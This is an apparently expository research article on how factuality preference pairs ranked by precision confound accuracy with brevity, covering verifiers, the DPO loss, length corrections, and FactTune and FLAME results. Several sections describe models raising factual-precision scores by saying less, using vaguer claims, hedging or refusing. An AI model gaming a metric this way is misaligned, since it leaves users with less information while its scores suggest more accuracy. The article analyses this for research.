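# Length and claim-count confounds in preference pairs ranked by factual precision

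## How factuality preference pairs are built and scored

Factuality tuning is a training stage meant to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. Long answers are hard to judge as a whole because they mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. Most methods therefore split an answer into claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and check every claim with an automatic system called the verifier. If the verifier extracts T claims from an answer and finds S of them supported by evidence, the answer's factual precision is S/T.

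A popular training method ranks pairs of answers by factual precision. Each preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the model learns to favour answers like the chosen one. Precise answers tend to be short, so if the chosen answers are regularly shorter than the rejected ones, the model can learn brevity instead of accuracy. This is a length confound. Even when both answers are the same length, the chosen one may make fewer claims, which is a claim-count confound. Precision alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model has become more accurate or has learned to say less.

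### From sampled answers to ranked pairs

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline in its simplest form. It starts with a list of prompts, such as requests for short biographies, and no model answers or human ratings. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A verifier extracts the claims from each answer, checks them against a reference text and returns the answer's precision, S/T. Every two answers to the same prompt form a pair. The answer with the higher precision becomes the chosen one, and pairs with equal scores are dropped. A prompt with n answers gives up to n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten answers give up to 45.

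Training has two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Tian and colleagues use all the sampled answers here, both good and bad. Only the second step, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the ranking, and it trains the model on a fixed set of pairs. The verifier is used only to prepare the training data, so the finished model answers questions without it.

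### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss that the training minimises. For a prompt with chosen answer c and rejected answer r, it is

L = −log σ( β · log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β · log[π(r)/π₀(r)] ),

averaged over all pairs. Here π(c) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole text of the chosen answer, given the prompt, and π₀(c) is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of SFT. Their ratio measures how much likelier the answer has become since DPO began. The same ratio for the rejected answer stands in the other term. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close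 to 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the difference inside the brackets is about 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down, more strongly for pairs the model still orders wrongly.

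The formula follows from a standard goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. A larger β penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily. The model that best meets this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance of one answer beating another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels in that difference, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability of the ranking in the data.

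The loss does not include S, T or precision, so it treats a pair with precisions of 0.81 and 0.80 the same way as one with 1.0 and 0.1. This is a reason to require a minimum gap in precision, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) does. The loss also does not include the reason an answer was chosen, so any feature that regularly separates chosen texts from rejected ones can help lower it, and length is easier for a model to learn than whether claims are true.

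### What each verifier counts

The label on a pair depends on two counts, which verifiers compute in different ways. The oldest of the three verifiers in common use is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed for biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the original software works. It splits an answer into sentences and asks a language model, with worked examples in the prompt, to break each sentence into separate facts. For each fact, it retrieves the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, places them before the fact, adds the question "True or False?" and reads the reply.

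The splitting is very fine. Min and colleagues split one example sentence, about the astronaut Michael Collins joining NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963 and serving as a back-up pilot for Gemini 7, into eight facts. Five of them are nested: Collins became an astronaut, became one of the third group, became one of the third group selected, and so on until NASA and the year are included. All eight carry the same weight, so S rises by eight if the sentence is true.

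SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps FActScore's extraction step and adds two more. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "his film" with the name of the film and its director. It then checks whether each claim is relevant to the original question and verifies only those that are (*FactBench*, 2024). For each of these claims, it writes a Google Search query, runs the search and reaches a verdict (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025). A true statement that no Wikipedia article mentions can therefore count as supported under SAFE but unsupported under FActScore.

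Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced VeriScore, which also searches Google but extracts claims more selectively. They objected that older systems treat every statement as checkable, so opinions, advice and figures of speech end up as unsupported claims. Their extractor takes only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, which lets it resolve pronouns without SAFE's rewriting step. By this standard, the sentence about Collins contains roughly two claims. VeriScore checks each claim against up to ten search results and counts it as unsupported if the results contradict it or are inconclusive.

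So T depends on the verifier as much as on the answer. Suppose an answer contains ten well-documented facts and five sentences of advice. If FActScore turns each piece of advice into one claim and finds no support for it on Wikipedia, precision is 10/15. If VeriScore skips the advice, as it is designed to, precision is 10/10. Changing the verifier can therefore reverse the label on a pair even though both texts stay the same.

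### Two answers under five rules

Suppose a prompt asks for a biography. Answer A makes 5 claims, all supported, and answer B makes 20, of which 16 are supported. A's precision is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, so a recipe that ranks by precision alone marks A as chosen, although B contains 11 more supported claims along with 4 unsupported ones.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only precision, and that a model can raise it by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. They recommend reporting it with the refusal rate and the average number of facts. Chen and colleagues similarly report the detail level, S, alongside precision. B leads 16 to 5 on detail level.

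Others fold the amount said into a single score. Nobody can list every fact that a good biography ought to contain, so recall in the usual sense is out of reach. The substitute is a target number K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts a user would want. Recall at K is S/K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

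F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

With K = 20, answer A has a recall of 5/20 = 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Answer B has a recall of 16/20 = 0.80, which equals its precision, so its F1 is also 0.80.

The result depends on K. When S does not exceed K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). A wins for any target up to 6, and B wins for any target from 7 upwards. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the compared models produce in a given domain, so the target depends on which models are compared. Chen and colleagues call such a constant semi-arbitrary and prefer the raw count for that reason. F1@K also mildly rewards guessing. When S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above S/(T + K). This threshold is 5/25 for answer A, so a claim with a one-in-four chance of being right would raise A's expected score.

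FActScore has a correction of its own, a penalty for very short answers. It belongs to the released software; the 2023 paper does not contain it. The instructions that Min (2023) published with the code set a threshold γ of ten facts, roughly two sentences, and a user can switch the penalty off by setting γ to 0. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, print a formula for it. Precision is multiplied by

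p = exp((1 − γ)/T) if T ≤ γ,

and stays as it is for longer answers. For answer A this gives p = exp(−9/5), about 0.17. The formula has an odd cliff, though: an answer with ten claims keeps 41% of its score and one with eleven keeps all of it. A bracket may have slipped. The variant exp(1 − γ/T) climbs smoothly to 1 at ten claims and would leave A with 0.37. B comes out ahead on either reading.

| Rule | Answer A (5 of 5) | Answer B (16 of 20) | Ranked first |
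|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, S/T | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Detail level, S | 5 | 16 | B |
| Recall at 20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | B |
| F1@20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| FActScore with penalty, γ = 10 | 0.17 (or 0.37) | 0.80 | B |

The penalty applies only in extreme cases. It does not apply when a model's biographies shrink from 60 claims to 12, but F1@K with a target of 40 would penalize that drop.

### Four ways of saying less

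Answers A and B differ in their number of claims. A model can also give less information in other ways, and each affects the scores differently.

A response can use fewer words without losing a fact. For example, "Marie Curie, as many people know, was born in the city of Warsaw in the year 1867" can be shortened to "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". S and T should stay the same, so only a word count would show the change.

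A model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. For example, it can write "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and leave out the year, which it might have gotten wrong. This lowers the answer's level of detail, and also its F1@K if the answer has fewer than K supported claims. Word count is a poor measure of this change because the model can replace the dropped claims with padding.

Vaguer claims are harder to detect. "Marie Curie was born in Europe in the nineteenth century" still gives a place and a time, so an extractor may well find as many claims as before, and these are less likely to be wrong. Every rule in the table gives all supported claims equal weight, so none penalizes the less precise place and date. A model can therefore give the reader less information while keeping its length and claim count steady.

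Finally, the model can hedge or refuse. Given "Marie Curie may have been born in Warsaw", the extractor can drop the "may" and produce a plain claim to check, keep it and produce a claim that is almost impossible to refute, or skip the sentence. A refusal contains no claims, so S/T is 0/0. FActScore is defined as an average over only the prompts that a model answers, which leaves refusals out, but the software does this only if its refusal detector is turned on, and it is off by default. VeriScore averages F1@K over all prompts and scores a refusal as zero.

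## Why the answer with the higher share of true claims tends to say less

Short answers tend to win when answers are ranked by precision, even though the ranking ignores length. The main reason is that language models usually put their most reliable facts first. Suppose a biography opens with 5 claims that each have a 95% chance of being true, such as the person's nationality and profession, and then adds 15 more at 60%. If the answer stops after the opening, its expected precision is 0.95. The full answer contains 4.75 + 9 = 13.75 true claims on average, out of 20, so its expected precision is 0.69. The extra claims add, on average, 9 true claims and 6 false ones.

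Adding a claim lowers an answer's expected precision whenever the claim's probability of being true is below the answer's current precision. For example, if an answer's precision is 0.95, adding a claim that is 90% likely to be true lowers its expected precision.

### Where the errors fall

Min and colleagues found this decline when they had people check biographies from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. The later parts were clearly less precise for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggested that this happens because the facts that come first are also the ones repeated most often in training data, and because an early error can lead to more errors.

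In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured how sharply true claims separate from the false ones that follow. For each biography, they found the point that best divides the two, then averaged the share of true claims before it and the share of false claims after it. A perfect separation scores 1, and a mixture in no particular order scores around 0.5. Biographies by Meta's Llama-2-70B averaged 0.78. Picking the best dividing point raises the score of any sequence, so they also compared the biographies with random shuffles of their claims. The separation was statistically significant in more than 40% of the biographies.

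They then tried stopping the model early. One rule ended the text as soon as the end-of-text marker was among the most likely next tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time).

| When the text stops | Claims per biography | Precision | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the normal limit | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| End marker among the 5 likeliest tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 43% |
| End marker among the 10 likeliest tokens | 5.4 | 70.3% | 19% |
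| At the best dividing point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 42% |

The last row is an upper bound, because finding the dividing point requires the labels. The third row uses no labels, and precision still rises by 26 points. The model is the same in every row, so the whole gain comes from writing less.

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors concentrate near the end of long document summaries, where the facts come from a source text and not from the model's memory. But *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of answers with up to 12 claims. It had too few longer answers to test them reliably.

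### Changing only the requested length

Long and short answers usually differ in more than length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people and only the requested length changed, from 100 to 500 words. The verifier checked each claim against Wikipedia and ran a Google search for any claim that Wikipedia did not support. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims.

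Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These drops are small relative to the gain in content. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the 500-word biography contains about 4.8 times as many true claims as the 100-word one. The additional 400 words would have a precision of about 89.5%, compared with 60% in the worked example.

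Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop:

- **Errors leading to more errors.** They put false details into the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the rest of the biography it was 91.2%, against 90.8% without the false details. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, and the effect then disappeared.
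- **The growing amount of text before each claim.** They had the model write about the person's early life or personal life first, at various lengths, and then write 200 words about the person's career. The career section stayed at roughly 92.5% precision however much text came before it.
- **Running out of reliable facts.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

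The experiment supported only the third explanation, and only indirectly, because it varied the topics and did not examine what the model had stored. The evidence fits the first of the two reasons Min and colleagues suggested and counts against the second. Most of the decline comes early, with precision falling from 97.1% in the first sentence to 92.0% in the second, close to the 90.8% average for everything after the first sentence.

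### Small counts give extreme scores

Chance also affects which answers rank highest. Suppose every claim has a 70% chance of being true, whether the answer is short or long. An answer with 3 claims will be entirely true 34% of the time (0.7³), and one with 20 claims 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰). A method that keeps only the most precise of several answers will therefore favour short ones, even when their claims are no more reliable. Chen and colleagues choose their SFT targets this way, keeping the most precise of ten answers.

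Preference pairs also need a rejected answer, and chance tends to give short answers the lowest scores as well as the highest. The 3-claim answer has a precision of one third or less 22% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for the 20-claim answer. Among five answers of each size, the most precise has 3 claims in about 88% of cases, and the least precise has 3 claims in about 73%.

If 3-claim and 20-claim answers are paired at random and each claim has a 70% chance of being true, the 3-claim answer wins 52% of the time. This small advantage disappears at 50% reliability and shifts to the longer answer at 30%. Chance alone therefore doesn't necessarily make chosen answers shorter than rejected ones, and a strong, consistent gap needs another cause. A drop in reliability as answers get longer is enough to produce one. In the earlier example, where the first 5 claims are 95% reliable and the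 next 15 are 60% reliable, the 5-claim answer beats a separately written 20-claim answer about 94% of the time.

### Four points of precision and the gaps in real pairs

Zhao and colleagues measured a much gentler drop than the one in that example. Whether it could produce a length gap in real training data depends on how much answers to the same prompt differ in length.

ChatGPT's biographies in the study by Min and colleagues had about 35 claims in 155 words. At that rate, a 200-word answer has about 45 claims and a 250-word answer about 56. On the GPT-4o curve, the extra 50 words lower precision by about 0.3 points. Random variation between two such answers is about 5 points, so the shorter one would have higher precision only around 52% of the time. If the answers were 100 and 500 words long, the shorter one would be more precise about three times in four, but answers sampled from one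 prompt rarely differ that much in length.

The drop is also too small to explain the precision gaps. Chen and colleagues keep a pair only if the two precisions differ by more than 10 points, which is over twice the total decline from 100 to 500 words. Chance can account for much of a gap that size. If ten answers have 45 claims each and every claim has a 92% chance of being true, the highest and lowest precision will differ by about 12 points on average.

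Length and precision may be more strongly linked in real pairs than this experiment suggests. GPT-4o is a strong model, and precision fell much more steeply with length in Llama-2-70B's biographies, although a different verifier scored them. Prompted length is also a special case. A model told to write 100 words can select material to fit, whereas a model given no target length may run long because it has drifted into details it cannot reliably get right.

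Chen and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that removing false statements shortens an answer. If one answer has 16 supported claims out of 20 and another has only those 16, the second is shorter and more precise, with no loss of supported claims. The pair is a good example of accuracy, but because the answers also differ in length, a model trained on it can learn to prefer shorter answers instead.

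### How DPO enlarges a length gap

A model generates an answer token by token, so each log-probability in the DPO loss is a sum with one term per token. One of those terms is the log-probability of the token that ends the answer, and changing that term alone can lower the loss.

Consider a model that stops with a probability of 10% at the end of each sentence, and so writes ten sentences on average. Suppose training raises this probability to 20% and changes nothing else. For an answer of n sentences, the log-ratio log(π/π₀) becomes

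(n − 1) · log(0.8/0.9) + log(0.2/0.1).

The second term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. If the chosen answer has five sentences and the rejected one has ten, the log-ratios differ by 5 × 0.118 = 0.59. With β at 0.1, halving the average answer length lowers the loss on that pair from 0.693 to 0.664 without making any claim more accurate.

Even if shorter answers win only slightly more often in the training data, the model's outputs can shorten by much more than the length gap between the paired answers. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by two sentences and the shorter one wins 55% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives the shorter answer a 55% chance of winning, which requires a margin of 0.20 inside the logistic function. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 2.0, or 1.0 for each extra sentence. The chance of writing another sentence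 then falls from 90% to 33%, and the average answer shrinks from ten sentences to 1.5. This example exaggerates the effect, because real training can lower the loss in other ways and usually stops well short of this point.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found such an exaggeration in the other direction, toward longer answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences in which the chosen answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7 tokens for dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries). After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average. A smaller β gave longer answers, as the stopping example would predict.

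The reward implied by the trained model, β · log(π/π₀), had little or no correlation with length on the training answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers that the trained model wrote itself. Checking only the training pairs can therefore miss the correlation with length.

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen answer was always longer in the first subset and always shorter in the second. The starting model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. DPO on the first subset raised the average to 51.0, while DPO on the second lowered it to 40.6. With the second subset, the score for following instructions fell from 37.2 to 6.0. These results show that a one-sided length gap can damage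 a model, although the benchmarks do not measure the detail or factuality of long answers.

Lu and colleagues argue that because DPO sums over tokens, a longer chosen answer inflates the margin between the two answers and a shorter one deflates it, so DPO learns too little from good short answers. The formula supports this only in part. A longer text does contribute more terms to the update, but a small margin gives a pair more weight in the next update, which works against the effect they describe.

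### A length penalty that points the wrong way

Park and colleagues designed their remedy for models that write too much. They subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and α is a positive constant. The derivation then runs as for plain DPO, and the loss gains one term, which is added inside the logistic function:

α(|c| − |r|).

When the chosen answer is longer, the new term is positive and accounts for part of the preference in advance, so the pair has less influence on training. The term is negative when the chosen answer is shorter, which gives the pair more influence. For example, with α = 0.01, a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150, the term is −0.5, which raises the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.62. With the lengths swapped, the weight would be 0.38.

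The chosen answer in a factuality pair tends to be the shorter one, so this penalty adds to the shortening. In the stopping example, if two sentences are 50 tokens, the margin the model has to reach rises from 0.20 to 0.70. A negative α would instead reward every extra token equally, whether it belonged to padding, a false claim or a true one. Park and colleagues note that their derivation also works for quantities other than length. The number of supported claims, S, could replace |y| with a negative α, which would reward only supported claims.

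Another option is to remove length from the comparison. SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, draws an equal number of tokens at random from both answers and adds up the terms for only those tokens. On the subset with shorter chosen answers, it raised the benchmark average from 40.6 to 49.7, back to where the model had started. Others divide each log-ratio by the length of its answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends this averaging to counter long-windedness, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes using it in training.

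Neither method removes the reward for stopping early, because both adjust for the number of terms in the sum, and the decision to stop is one of those terms. In the example with five and ten sentences, the shorter answer keeps about 69% of its original advantage on average under SamPO. Averaging also leaves the shorter answer with an advantage, because the decision to stop is a larger share of a short text.

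Developers have also tested most of these corrections on the problem of overly long answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports outputs 10–40% shorter as a benefit of its method, but in factuality tuning the same shortening would be a warning sign. A length penalty also does not remove the dependence on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that length still explained 19–37% of the variation in implied reward on the model's own answers in 11 of the 12 penalised settings that Park and colleagues tested.

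*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) compared several length corrections on human preferences that favoured longer answers. Plain DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens. Park and colleagues' length penalty reduced this to 311 tokens at α = 0.005, but the implied reward then favoured shorter answers. At α = 0.02, which Ferrara and colleagues give as the published strength, answers fell to 138 tokens. SamPO produced answers of 421 tokens, longer than plain DPO's.

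Ferrara and colleagues' own method adds a bias term to the loss when one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and learns the term's size from the data. The term can take either sign, so on factuality pairs it could learn a bias towards short answers and give those pairs less weight. The method removed about half of the lengthening on the human preferences, but Ferrara and colleagues did not test it on factuality labels.

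It is provably impossible to tell from rankings alone whether an attribute makes answers better or judges merely favour it, so someone has to decide how much of the preference counts as bias. In factuality data, part of the advantage of short answers is real, because they often contain a smaller share of errors. A correction that treats the whole advantage as bias would discard some of the information about accuracy, while one that treats none of it as bias would leave the model free to learn brevity.

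## Pairs ranked by precision alone, and pairs checked for helpfulness: FactTune and FLAME

FactTune and FLAME are two early methods of factuality tuning, and neither controlled for the length of the paired answers. In FactTune, Tian and colleagues ranked pairs only by a factuality score. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also compared the helpfulness of the two answers and discarded pairs that differed too much in helpfulness. Some of the tuned models stated more true facts than before and others fewer, so this kind of training risks the confound but does not always produce it.

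### Ranking by evidence or by confidence

Tian and colleagues kept every pair with unequal scores, no matter how little the scores differed or how much the lengths did. Ten biographies of each of 288 people yielded at most 12,960 pairs, and a second task, questions about medical conditions, yielded at most 13,500. The researchers tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models from Meta, Llama-1 and Llama-2.

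FactTune compared two kinds of score. One was precision as measured by FActScore, and the other used the model's confidence and needed no reference text. To measure confidence, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question. For example, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello became a question about which instrument he plays. Llama-1 then answered the question 20 times, and a program grouped the matching answers. Suppose the question is about his birth year, and 14 answers are 1955 and 6 are 1953. The "maximum confidence" is the share of the largest group, 0.7. The "expected confidence" is the sum of the squared shares, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The score of the whole text is the average over all its claims.

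Precision and confidence are both averages over claims, so neither rises just because a text contains more claims. But adding true claims with low confidence lowers only the confidence score. Suppose one biography makes ten true claims, each with a confidence of 0.9, and another makes the same ten plus five more true claims, each with a confidence of 0.5. Both have a precision of 1.0, so FActScore produces a tie and the pair drops out. The average confidence is 0.90 for the first and 0.77 for the second, so the confidence score marks the shorter text as chosen.

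### More true claims in one variant, fewer in another

The table gives the average counts for biographies of 125 people who were not in the training data. Precision is the published average, and F1@20 is calculated from the average counts.

| Model and training | True claims (S) | False claims | All claims (T) | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.54 | 6.54 | 20.08 | 0.696 | 0.68 |
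| Llama-1, FActScore pairs | 14.51 | 3.74 | 18.25 | 0.812 | 0.76 |
| Llama-1, maximum-confidence pairs | 9.74 | 2.42 | 12.16 | 0.819 | 0.61 |
| Llama-1, expected-confidence pairs | 10.84 | 3.28 | 14.12 | 0.790 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2, SFT only | 13.47 | 6.49 | 19.96 | 0.687 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2, FActScore pairs | 19.32 | 2.76 | 22.08 | 0.880 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2, maximum-confidence pairs | 11.74 | 3.51 | 15.25 | 0.783 | 0.67 |
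| Llama-2, expected-confidence pairs | 12.68 | 3.69 | 16.37 | 0.797 | 0.70 |

After training on pairs ranked by FActScore, both models made more true claims and fewer false ones, and Llama-2 made more claims in total. The pair selection had no safeguard against brevity, but the models did not gain precision by saying less.

Both models made fewer true claims after training on confidence pairs. Llama-1 trained on maximum confidence made 39% fewer claims overall and 28% fewer true ones. It still had the highest precision of the four Llama-1 models, just ahead of the FActScore variant, which made almost five more true claims per biography. On F1@20, the maximum-confidence model scored below both the FActScore variant and the model that had only SFT.

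The treatment of uncertain details may explain only part of the difference, because confidence pairs did not reduce detail on the medical questions. Llama-1's true and relevant claims rose from 10.0 to 11.5 per answer with either confidence score, and Llama-2's rose from 10.7 to about 12.9. The FActScore variants reached 12.6 and 13.3.

Llama-2's large gain may also come partly from a weak starting point. Tian and colleagues sampled the training answers from Llama-1, and after SFT on them Llama-2 made almost exactly as many true and false claims as Llama-1. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's conversational version, made 21.41 true claims and 6.30 false ones. SFT on a weaker model's answers may have held Llama-2 back, and DPO may then have brought some of its knowledge back into use.

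Tuning Llama-2-Chat on FActScore pairs raised its precision from 0.774 to 0.821. Its false claims fell from 6.30 to 4.38, but its true claims also fell, from 21.41 to 20.02, and accounted for about 42% of the net reduction in claims. The model lost some detail, whereas the same ranking rule had added detail to another model.

These figures come from the ICLR 2024 version of Tian and colleagues' paper. The first version, from November 2023, tested only 59 people and had different baselines. The table gives counts as true + false = total.

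| Model | SFT only | FActScore pairs | Maximum-confidence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 13.78 + 12.16 = 25.94 | 14.81 + 3.75 = 18.56 | 10.59 + 2.94 = 13.53 |
| Llama-2 | 12.19 + 5.19 = 17.38 | 17.06 + 2.00 = 19.06 | 11.31 + 2.06 = 13.37 |

The pattern in true claims is the same in both versions, but the reduction in false claims shrank from 69% in the first to 43% in the second. It shrank because the Llama-1 baseline made 12.16 false claims per biography in the first version and 6.54 in the second, while the FActScore variant stayed at about 3.75. The later figures are better to quote because they cover twice as many people.

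### Plainer prose and repeated film titles

The style of the answers changed too. In the first version of the paper, Tian and colleagues noted that the sentences were simpler and more direct, with less storytelling, and that some biographies no longer followed the order of the person's life. GPT-4 rated the FActScore variant as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 samples and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 samples. For the conference version, they asked GPT-4 which texts were more fluent. It preferred the FActScore variant to the SFT model in 33% of 100 cases, but preferred the expected-confidence variant in 80% and the maximum-confidence variant in 75%, both of which had lost true claims in biographies.

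FactTune describes the tuned answers as "somewhat terser" and gives biographies of the film-maker Greta Gerwig as an example. The SFT model names five films. The FActScore variant names three, and lists two of them, *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America*, twice, first as films she starred in and then as films she wrote and directed. An extractor can count claims from both sentences, so the number of true claims can rise while the reader learns about fewer films. The tuned biography also keeps an error, an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, which Gerwig directed but did not appear in.

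To check that training had not merely exploited the verifier, Tian and colleagues hired people to count the facts and errors in 25 answers per model, using the relevant Wikipedia article. Precision on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6% by the human counts and from 66.9% to 92.1% by FActScore. On medical questions it rose from 66.2% to 83.8% by the human counts and from 53.4% to 80.6% by FActScore. The gain is therefore real, although FActScore overstated it on medical questions. The human figures are ratios, so they don't measure how much information the answers contained.

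### More accurate examples, less accurate models

Lin and colleagues began with a pilot study that repeated the FactTune recipe on Llama-2 7B, using biographies of 495 people for training and 183 for testing. These people ranged from famous to obscure, whereas FactTune's biographies were of well-known people. They also tested whether using better texts as the chosen answers would help. To produce these texts, they let the model look up Wikipedia passages before writing, which raised its precision from 39.1% to 55.4%.

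| Model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with examples in the prompt | – | – | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untuned, with Wikipedia passages | – | – | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | – | – | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on Wikipedia-aided answers | – | – | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Its own, more precise | Its own, less precise | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
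| DPO | Wikipedia-aided | Its own, unaided | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on pairs of the model's own answers helped modestly, adding 2.0 true claims and removing 1.1 false ones relative to SFT. Training on pairs with Wikipedia-aided answers made the model much less accurate, even though the chosen texts were far more accurate than the rejected ones. The resulting model, which could not look anything up, made 47.6 claims per biography, and almost three quarters of them were false.

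Lin and colleagues attribute this to details in the aided texts that the model does not know. Since it cannot learn every such fact from a few examples, it learns to write details of that kind and makes them up. Claim counts do not explain the result, because the aided texts for the test people contained slightly fewer claims than the unaided ones (34.5 against 36.4). A model that had learned only that difference would have written less. DPO can evidently pick up on other differences between chosen and rejected texts, some of which lead to longer answers.

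### A filter on helpfulness

The main FLAME experiments used Llama-2 70B and general instructions, which might be to write a history of coffee or a story about a pig that goes to the moon. The model classified each instruction by whether it needed factual knowledge. For those that did, it generated four answers, and a verifier measured their precision. The most precise answer became the chosen one in the preference pair, and the least precise became the rejected one.

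Lin and colleagues then compared the two answers' helpfulness. They had the model itself score each answer three times, from 1 to 5, for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity, and averaged the scores. If the averages differed by more than 0.5, they discarded the pair. Because each score is a whole number, the averages are multiples of a third, so the two answers in a remaining pair differ by at most a third of a point.

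This limit removes pairs in which the precise answer is much worse because it leaves out what the user asked for, as well as pairs in which it is much better. It constrains length only indirectly, so an answer with 5 claims and one with 20 can still form a pair if the judge finds both adequate. Chen and colleagues later matched pairs on length itself.

Filtering left 3,315 factuality pairs. Lin and colleagues combined them with 18,454 helpfulness pairs, in which the chosen answer was the one the judge scored highest. The helpfulness pairs work against brevity more directly, because such judges tend to give higher scores to long, detailed answers.

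FLAME's comparison of selection rules does not isolate the effect of the helpfulness filter. Pairing the most and least precise answers gave 44.9% precision on biographies. Using every pair with a precision gap of at least 0.2 instead raised the number of pairs to 5,126, but precision only to 45.0%. Ranking answers by a weighted sum of helpfulness and precision gave 6,340 pairs and 45.1% precision. All three runs included the helpfulness pairs, which may have mattered more than the selection rule.

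### Results for each kind of pair

The next table shows how each kind of pair affects biographies of the 183 test people. The win rate comes from Alpaca Eval, a set of 805 general instructions. It is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the answer from the model trained on helpfulness pairs, so that model's own rate is 50%.

| Training | Win rate | Precision | True claims | False claims | All claims |
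|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 47.9 |
| SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 |
| SFT, then factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 54.0 |
| Full FLAME: changed SFT, then both | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 54.4 |

Training on helpfulness pairs alone added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so only about 30% of the added claims were true. Training on factuality pairs alone removed 1.3 true claims and 2.9 false ones. The model trained on both kept most of the added detail, and its precision was close to that of SFT.

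The full method also changed the SFT stage. For the 1,013 of 3,200 training instructions that needed facts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the untuned model's answers, in line with the pilot study. Compared with a model trained with ordinary SFT followed by helpfulness pairs, the model trained with full FLAME made 1.3 more true claims and 6.5 fewer false ones, and its precision was 5.6 points higher.

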